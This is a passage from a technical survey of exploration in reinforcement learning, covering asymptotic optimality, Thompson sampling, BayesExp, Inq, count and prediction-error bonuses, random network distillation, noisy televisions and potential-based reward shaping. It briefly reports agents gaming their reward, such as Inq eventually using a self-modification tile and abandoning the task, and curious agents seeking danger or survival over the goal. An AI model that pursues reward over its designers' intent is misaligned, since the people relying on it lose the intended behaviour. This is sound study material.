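Leike and Hutter consider both programming languages unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could require that a short program can translate an ordinary language into the new one. The dogmatic language with $\varepsilon=0.01$ passes this test easily, since running ordinary programs on it takes only seven extra bits.

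### Optimality in the long run

The same constructions undermine two older standards for judging agents. The first is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard when the list contains all computable environments, because some environment rewards that policy's choices and punishes any alternative. The second standard, a policy's average value across environments, does rank policies, but a different prior can reverse the ranking.

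Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior, because it requires eventual success in every environment of a class. Write the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's own value as

$$\Delta_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, $\Delta_t$ tends to 0. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the average $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k$ tends to 0.

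Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent pulls the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 10 such pulls in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million, so the average gap between the optimal value and the agent's value vanishes, and the agent is weakly optimal. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap returns to at least 0.1 at each of those pulls, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

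Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The agent has to keep exploring forever in case something has changed, and a deterministic agent's value falls each time it explores. A random policy can avoid this by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It then explores about 14 times in the first million steps and never stops completely, but its chance of exploring at any particular late step is tiny.

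Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 0.5 per step and another to an inescapable pit with no reward. An agent that enters the pit at the first step is optimal from then on, because no policy can do better from inside the pit. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) also notes that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, since any of them might hide treasure.

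Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have collected from the beginning. The agent in the pit therefore has a regret of 500 after 1,000 steps. In an unknown world with traps, no agent can guarantee that its regret per step will tend to 0. Leike and colleagues obtain this guarantee only for environments where an agent can recover from any past behaviour with a loss of reward that shrinks over time.

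### Thompson sampling and BayesExp

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for problems like the multi-armed bandit. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which gives it time to carry out long plans, and then draws again. The true environment's weight doesn't fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false hypothesis predicts more reward than the agent can really get, the agent will eventually draw it, follow its policy and find that the prediction was wrong. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]$ tends to 0, a property called asymptotic optimality in mean.

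Their proof doesn't settle whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling that way. It is not strongly optimal, as a counterexample shows. In the counterexample, staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a two-step detour leads to something better if a path has opened. The path may open at an unknown time or never. If it never opens, the agent still keeps sampling hypotheses in which it has opened, so it takes the detour less and less often but never stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back after the first step of each detour would raise the agent's value by at least 0.045, but the agent follows the sampled plan to the end.

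BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, explores in bursts. It normally maximises expected reward. When the expected information gain from a knowledge-seeking policy over the next effective horizon exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually pursues even small amounts of information. If its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the bursts become rarer. Between bursts, its beliefs about every course of action within its horizon are approximately accurate. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

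Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be best in some environment it considers possible, so it may never learn facts that make no difference to reward. BayesExp explores everything it can learn about, including the consequences of actions that no reward-maximiser would take. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must sometimes take actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

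Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose lever 1 always gives 0.99 points, one of 1,000 other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls lever 1 from the start and loses 10 points over 1,000 steps compared with an agent that knows the best lever. A Thompson sampler that redraws after every pull tries about 500 worthless levers first and loses about 500 points. Once it finds the best lever, it gains only 0.01 points more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent, so it takes almost 50,000 further steps to catch up.

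### Inq: information by expedition

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), the first agent known to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter had listed this property as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only deterministic policies, and Inq acts partly at random.

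Inq explores through expeditions. An expedition of length $m$ is the plan for $m$ consecutive steps that has the highest expected information gain, with a response prepared for every percept that might arrive on the way. At each step, Inq does the following:

1. It finds the best expedition of every length that could start now.
2. It also considers the best expeditions that could have started one step ago, two steps ago and so on, provided they would still be under way.
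3. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability
$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$
where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain expected at the start of the expedition and $\eta$ is a constant.
4. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximises expected reward.

The second item gives Inq a chance to finish an expedition it has started. For example, if an empty three-step corridor leads to an informative room, only an expedition of at least three steps is expected to yield any information. After the first step, Inq can continue with the original plan or go back to collecting reward, since it decides again at every step. If an agent instead committed to long expeditions, its value would fall sharply each time it set out, and these falls would recur forever.

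The probability is proportional to expected information gain until it reaches a cap, which ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. The caps fall quickly with length:

| Length of expedition | Cap at each stage | Total cap over all stages | Chance of choosing every step in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
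| 4 | 1/80 | 1/20 | 1/40,960,000 |

The last column assumes that the expedition is informative enough to reach the cap. It also ignores cases where the expedition's next action is the same as the reward-maximising action or the next action of another expedition. Even so, Inq could take a very long time to complete an expedition of only four steps that conflicts with its other plans, and its optimality theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

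### Why Inq eventually gets it right

The proof relies on the fact that a finite-entropy prior limits total information gain. To make the entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, which favour simple environments slightly more than AIXI's usual prior does.

If Inq gives an expedition of fixed length $m$ probability $\rho$ at each stage, it completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$. The expected information gain from the expedition is at least $\rho/\eta$. Each opportunity therefore contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information the agent expects to gain over its lifetime. If $\rho$ exceeded some positive level infinitely often, these contributions would add up to more than the finite amount there is to learn. So $\rho$ tends to 0 for every length, and the total probability of exploring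 also tends to 0.

Inq's exploration fades only because even the best expedition would give it almost no new information. As with the pure information-seeker, once the information gain from the best $m$-step expedition has fallen close to zero, Inq's predictions must be nearly correct for every $m$-step plan, including plans it never carries out.

If Inq's predictions are accurate for every plan and $m$ is long enough to cover nearly all the remaining discount weight, the action Inq estimates to be best is nearly the best one available. Inq nearly always takes that action because it has almost stopped exploring, so its value approaches the optimum.

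The Bayes-optimal agent with two levers stops exploring when it no longer expects the information to make up for the reward lost by exploring, whereas Inq explores less only when little information remains. A dogmatic prior can't permanently keep Inq from deviating either, because Inq would still learn something by doing so.

Accurate knowledge doesn't make reward a better measure of what the designer wants. If Inq's horizon includes something like the self-modification tile in Aslanides's maze, Inq will eventually learn how much reward that feature brings and abandon the intended task.

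### Why the horizon must stay bounded

The theorem requires a bounded horizon: for every $\varepsilon$, some fixed number of steps must cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, regardless of the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but the discount $1/k^2$ doesn't, because the number of steps needed to cover 90% of the remaining weight grows from about 900 at step 100 to about 9,000 at step 1,000.

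Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but a growing horizon requires predictions over more and more steps. By the time the agent can accurately predict the outcomes of 900-step plans, its horizon may have grown to 9,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

A bounded horizon makes it harder to guarantee low regret. Suppose a mistake leaves an agent ten steps away from a permanent reward of 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent's value falls to 0.35 whether the mistake happens at step 10 or step one million. If its horizon grew with age, the same ten-step delay would reduce its value less and less. The guarantee from Leike and colleagues requires the value lost during recovery to shrink in this way, so under geometric discounting it excludes even some environments where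 every mistake is reversible.

Inq is not computable, and no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. With a finite list of candidate environments, Inq becomes computable and its method of exploring still works.

### Inq in a grid world

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling in AIXIjs. As in Aslanides's maze experiments, the dispenser gave a reward with 75% probability and the planner had a six-step horizon. They used 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids and a discount factor of 0.99, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They set Inq's constant $\eta$ to 1 and found that values up to 1 worked well.

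On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the six-step planning limit explains the difference. When the Thompson sampler draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, its planner finds no reward within range, so the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to head for tiles they haven't visited.

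The size of the grid makes this explanation plausible. Starting from a corner, an agent can reach at most 28 tiles within six steps, which is 28% of the smaller grid but only 7% of the larger one. A Thompson sampler with a longer planning horizon would walk towards the distant dispenser it had sampled, so the result may be due more to the planner than to Thompson sampling.

The experiment also doesn't test the property that distinguishes Inq from BayesExp in Inq's theorem, and the two agents performed about the same. Inq's expeditions could last at most six steps, which hold only about 6% of the discount weight at $\gamma=0.99$. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring well in these worlds just means visiting new tiles. The results do show that an agent can seek information as a means to reward without performing worse than the alternatives.

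### Random exploration without a model

Acting at random is a far simpler way to explore than calculating information gain, but Cohen and colleagues explain why it can fail if the rate of exploration falls over time. Suppose an agent acts randomly with probability $1/t$, but an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over the agent's infinite life, the expected number of random actions at those steps is $1/2+1/4+1/8+\ldots=1$, so the agent may easily miss the opportunity every time. Inq doesn't have this weakness, because its chance of exploring depends on what remains to be learned, not on the time step.

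Keeping the rate of random exploration constant avoids the problem but has a drawback. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a guarantee for one such agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIXI, BayesExp and Inq learn to predict their environment and plan with those predictions. AIQI instead predicts the discounted reward that will follow each possible action, using an average of many candidate predictors weighted by their past success. It picks an action at random with a fixed probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

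AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and stays there, with probability 1. It isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum, because it never stops acting at random. The proof uses an exploration rate of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, which for a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 is at most one random action in 10,000 steps on average. Any particular sequence of unusual actions will eventually happen, but a long one could take an enormous amount of time.

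The theorem also requires one of AIQI's candidate predictors to be correct about the rewards that AIQI will obtain. Those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself.

Learning only the value of actions has another drawback. Suppose a sequence of correct actions earns a reward of 1, while a different first action earns a certain 0.2. If AIQI learns from the history of a policy that completes the correct sequence only 10% of the time after starting it, AIQI values starting the sequence at 0.1 and prefers the certain 0.2. An agent with a model of the environment could calculate that it would earn 1 by completing the sequence itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way when it learns from another policy's history,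 even where AIXI would succeed.

They also compared a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, AIQI did better for the same computing time because it didn't have to simulate possible futures. With far more computation, the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance on these tasks. The tests therefore show that AIQI has an advantage in speed, but not that random exploration is as good as seeking information. AIQI began by acting almost entirely at random and gradually reduced this to 1% of steps, which does little harm in a tiny game where no mistake is permanent. Kim and Lee leave combining AIQI with a knowledge-seeking agent's exploration strategy to future work.

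## Exploration bonuses in trained systems

BayesExp and Inq calculate information gain from an explicit list of candidate environments. A learner that sees only camera images or video-game screens has no such list. It has neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that training fits to data, and it needs a cheap substitute for curiosity. The usual substitute is an exploration bonus $i_t$, which the learner computes itself and adds to the task reward $e_t$:

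$$r_t=e_t+\lambda i_t .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. An ordinary training algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of $r_t$. BayesExp and Inq keep the search for information separate from the search for reward, but here a single sum combines them, so the agent trades one off against the other.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonuses depend on how often the learner has tried something. MBIE-EB, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008, gives action $a$ in state $x$ the bonus

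$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state and $\beta$ is a constant.

The square root makes the bonus shrink at the same rate as the standard error of an average. For the lever that gives 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, the average after $N$ pulls has a standard error of $0.43/\sqrt N$, so with $\beta=1$ the bonus always equals 2.3 standard errors. If the first pull gives 0, the lever still scores $0+1=1$. The rival lever that always gives 0.5 scores $0.5+1/\sqrt N$, which falls below 1 after its fifth pull. The learner then goes back to the better lever, which the greedy learner never did.

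A bonus of $1/N$ would equal 2.3 standard errors after one pull but only 0.23 after a hundred, so a run of unlucky rewards could make the learner abandon an arm permanently. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus of at most $\beta/N$ can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour within a reasonable time.

Counting visits works only if states recur. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) mentions a simulated walking robot whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would produce a table with $10^{26}$ entries, and nearly all of them would stay at zero.

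Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced counts with pseudo-counts. Their learner has a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is. Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for a screen before it learns from that screen, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total count. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

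$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one viewing raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the learner had already seen the screen about twice, though it may have seen only similar ones. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.036 in this example.

Bellemare and colleagues also prove that the density model's information gain is at most $1/\hat N$. Together with Kolter and Ng's result, this means that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain can be too small to guarantee good exploration.

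The method was tested on Atari video games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

### Prediction error

A learner can also reward itself for being wrong. It trains a network $f$ to predict what follows each action and uses the squared error as the bonus:

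$$i_t=\big\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, and $\phi$ converts an image into a shorter list of features. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate them. With features learned by inferring the agent's last action, agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for features from an untrained network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

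In *Breakout*, hitting bricks creates patterns the agent hasn't seen, and losing sends it back to a familiar screen, so curiosity produces good play. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. But in some games, including *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put points where players will find something new. High scores in such games are therefore weak evidence that curiosity would lead agents to do what their own designers want elsewhere.

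The researchers had to hide the end of each game from the agents. Otherwise, because an agent implicitly receives zero reward after a game ends, agents earning positive curiosity bonuses would have learned to stay alive, and their scores would have overstated what curiosity can do. In *Breakout*, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

### Random network distillation

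Prediction error has several causes, and only one of them is a good reason to explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four: too little data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available predictor. Their method, random network distillation (RND), removes the second and third by changing what the learner predicts. A network $g$ with fixed random weights converts the current observation into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat g$ learns to imitate it:

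$$i_t=\big\|\hat g(x_t)-g(x_t)\big\|^2 .$$

The numbers are arbitrary, but they depend only on the observation, so each observation has one correct output to learn. The imitation is poor on observations unlike any in the training data, so the error measures novelty.

The table gives average final scores on five Atari games with sparse rewards. All three agents used the same training algorithm, PPO.

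| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next observation | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In *Pitfall!*, no agent found any positive reward.

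Part of this progress came from larger training runs and better base learners. Most of the RND experiments used almost two billion frames. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same, stronger base learner and found that the 2016 pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. It tested the RND bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it, so it doesn't settle which method is best.

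A bonus for rare experiences can also unintentionally reward risk-taking. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

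RND also fails when exploration requires long-term restraint. To finish the first level, an agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier brings immediate rewards. The bonus for saving keys is too small to offset those rewards, and the agent rarely finds the strategy by chance.

### Disagreement and estimated information gain

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several predictors, five in their experiments, on different random samples of the same experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

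$$i_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|f_k(x_t,a_t)-\bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. This is a rough version of expected information gain, which is also high where hypotheses disagree.

Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which still gives an error of 0.25 on every toss. But all five predictors approach 0.5, so their disagreement fades. After 100 tosses, the variance of their predictions is only about 0.0025.

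Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, prediction error still gave a higher bonus to the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both.

In an experiment with a robot arm and real objects, the disagreement agent touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts after 700 interactions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. The two trained agents used different training algorithms, and each was tested on only 80 steps, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference. More recently, *InDRiVE* (2025) used disagreement to train a driving system without task rewards. It measures disagreement inside a learned model of the world and uses RND and prediction error as baselines.

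VIME, the method that Houthooft and colleagues introduced, estimates information gain more directly. Its predictor is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each weight $\theta_i$ instead of a single value. The bonus is the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one after the learner sees a transition:

$$i_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big).$$

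Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for a neural network, so VIME represents each weight by an independent normal distribution. If an observation shifts the mean of one weight by half a standard deviation and leaves its spread unchanged, that weight contributes 0.18 bits to the information gain, which is summed over all weights.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks, such as driving a car out of a valley, that gave a reward only for success. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded. Agents given a prediction-error bonus also did badly, while VIME solved the tasks in most runs.

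VIME divides each gain by typical recent gains to keep the bonus on a consistent scale, which weakens its link to theory. If all gains shrink together, the divided bonus doesn't shrink with them, so a roughly constant bonus would remain once the model is complete. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the differences between steps still disappear. But in a task that ends at the goal, a constant positive bonus rewards the agent for taking longer to get there.

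### The noisy television

The standard test for exploration bonuses is a television that shows random images. Suppose watching it brings a bonus of 0.3 at every step for ever, while reaching a goal brings a single reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching for ever is worth

$$0.3+0.9\times0.3+0.9^2\times0.3+\ldots=\frac{0.3}{1-0.9}=3,$$

three times the value of the goal. The agent won't watch for a while and then leave, either. Each further step of watching adds 0.3 and costs only 0.1 by delaying the goal, so the agent always stays for one more. Any permanent bonus above 0.1 has this effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit drops to 0.01, so a more patient agent is easier to distract.

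A true information-gain bonus shrinks as the agent learns. If the television shows tosses of the coin with an unknown bias and each bit is worth one point, the average bonus falls from 0.28 points for the first toss to 0.09 for the sixth. By then, the agent loses more by delaying the goal than it gains by watching, so it leaves.

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues tested the effect of such a television in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. Without the television, an agent trained only on the task reward never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal. In a copy of this maze, Pathak and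 colleagues found that disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no television and better when there was one.

Noise can distract an agent even when no designer has added a noisy television to the environment. In the RND experiments, the Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had chosen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation scored 400 and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it couldn't know whether its next step would take it across, so its prediction error never disappeared.

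Several defences work only against certain kinds of noise. Features based on the agent's own actions are unaffected by a television that flickers by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that they fail once the agent has a remote control. RND can also reward watching noise, although in principle it should be immune because its target isn't random. A random image is usually new to the agent, and the imitating network can be wrong about each new image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carries the television through a maze and can watch it at any time, and RND gives its highest bonuses for watching.

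An older remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error falls. For the coin toss, the error stays at 0.25, so there is no progress and no bonus. Schmidhuber also proposed this in 1991, but measuring progress in large networks takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces a new version but still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

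A bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it adds the same expected total whatever the agent does. Otherwise, it may change which policy is best, depending on its size. A bonus that fades over training can distract the learner only temporarily, while one that resets every episode can do so permanently.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a bonus of the second kind. An agent in a small grid world must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. Each visit to a position earns a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits so far in that episode. With $\alpha=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.995$, an agent next to the goal loses about 0.005 for each step of delay. It earns 0.025 for visiting a new position and 0.006 even for a fourth visit, so it gets a higher return by wandering first. With $\alpha=0.005$ and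 $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses 0.01 for each step of delay, more than it earns from any visit.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared PPO with and without an RND bonus on 61 Atari games. The probability that a run with the bonus beat a run without it was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus helped greatly in a few games with rare rewards but hurt in others, such as *James Bond*. No single value of $\lambda$ worked well across the games they examined, so a designer can't know in advance whether the bonus will help on a new task.

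### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is the general practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses a bicycle to show how the added rewards can keep a learner from its goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To guide the bicycle, a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip earns 1 and, without discounting, cycling back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because its trainers had rewarded it for heading towards the goal and hadn't penalised it for heading away.

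The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over $N$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

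If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. On the bicycle's path, a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward adds 3 on the way out and subtracts 3 on the way back, so the round trip still reduces total reward by 2.

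Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any change to the rewards other than shaping with a potential or multiplying them all by a positive constant can make the learner's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several common algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A potential therefore acts like an initial guess that experience later corrects.

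Most exploration bonuses fall outside the theorem. Without discounting, potential-based rewards must sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. Novelty bonuses are never negative, so they can't cancel out. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the transition from one state to the next, but a visit count depends on earlier visits, and a network's error depends on everything it has trained on.

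Tasks that end raise another problem, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ no longer disappears and the agent may be able to choose where it finishes. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

### Repairing the bonus

The most obvious fix is to reduce $\lambda$ during training until the bonus disappears. This removes the permanent distraction, but the designer has to guess the schedule. Chen and colleagues found that a steady reduction did better overall than a constant bonus, but some games needed more exploration late in training. In *Carnival*, their method increased the bonus again near the end, and the score rose sharply.

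That method, EIPO, maximises reward plus bonus subject to a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\;J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi').$$

$J_E$ is the expected task reward, and $J_{E+I}$ also includes the bonus. Under the constraint, the bonus can affect only the choice among policies that earn the maximum task reward. This maximum isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. The first policy maximises $(1+\alpha)e_t+i_t$. When it earns less task reward than the second, $\alpha$ rises, which reduces the bonus's relative weight, and when it earns more, $\alpha$ falls.

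On the 61 games, a run with EIPO beat a run without a bonus with probability 0.65. In the games where RND already helped, the two methods had similar average scores and very wide confidence intervals, so EIPO's advantage comes mainly from avoiding harm in the other games. The results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus. The comparison policy can also be stuck on a poor strategy, in which case a policy can meet the constraint and still perform poorly.

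Forbes and colleagues instead turn the bonus into a potential-based reward. Their method, PBIM, gives the learner its bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step of the episode. If the episode has $N$ steps, the last bonus is

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n .$$

Suppose the first three steps of a four-step episode bring bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Their discounted total is 0.561. The last step subtracts 0.770, which discounts to 0.561, so the episode's discounted total bonus is zero whatever the agent did. Forbes and colleagues prove that this subtraction preserves the best policies if no bonus depends on the agent's later actions.

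A perfect planner would ignore the bonuses because they are worthless. PBIM helps only because a real learner responds to the early bonuses long before it connects them with the deduction at the end. Forbes and colleagues intend this, but the large deduction can also teach the learner that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, and those are often the places it should explore. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus from the bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is close to zero on average.

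The table shows their results in the key-and-door grid world. Episodes last at most 640 steps, so lengths near that limit mean the agent almost never reached the goal.

| Training reward | Small bonus: training steps needed | Small bonus: episode length | Large bonus: training steps needed | Large bonus: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
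| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The small bonus has $\alpha=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and the large one has $\alpha=0.025$ and $\gamma=0.995$. The second version of PBIM clearly helped where the plain bonus encouraged wandering, but with the small bonus, the plain version learned fastest. The theorem also applies to the first version of PBIM, which never converged in the harder setting, so preserving the best policy doesn't ensure that a learner will find it.

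Later methods relax the requirements. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises PBIM to a family of corrections called Generalized Reward Matching and proves that the family includes every potential-based method that preserves the best policies. All of these corrections make the expected total bonus independent of the agent's action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops that condition, so some actions may bring more bonus than others, as long as a correction during training keeps the best action best. The method improved on plain bonuses in a complex environment with extremely sparse rewards, where the earlier corrections failed.

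*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) takes a more general approach. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as treating every bonus as reward shaping in a larger problem whose state includes what the agent knows. Visit counts and learned models are then part of the state, so a bonus that depends on them no longer looks irregular.

All these repairs protect the task reward from the bonus, but they don't fix a task reward that poorly measures what the designer wants.

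### Bonuses in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration is hard here because only the final answer earns a reward and one early mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The model must therefore find a rare, coherent sequence of steps before it can learn much.

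*CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, to a question $q$, the bonus is the average negative log-probability:

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

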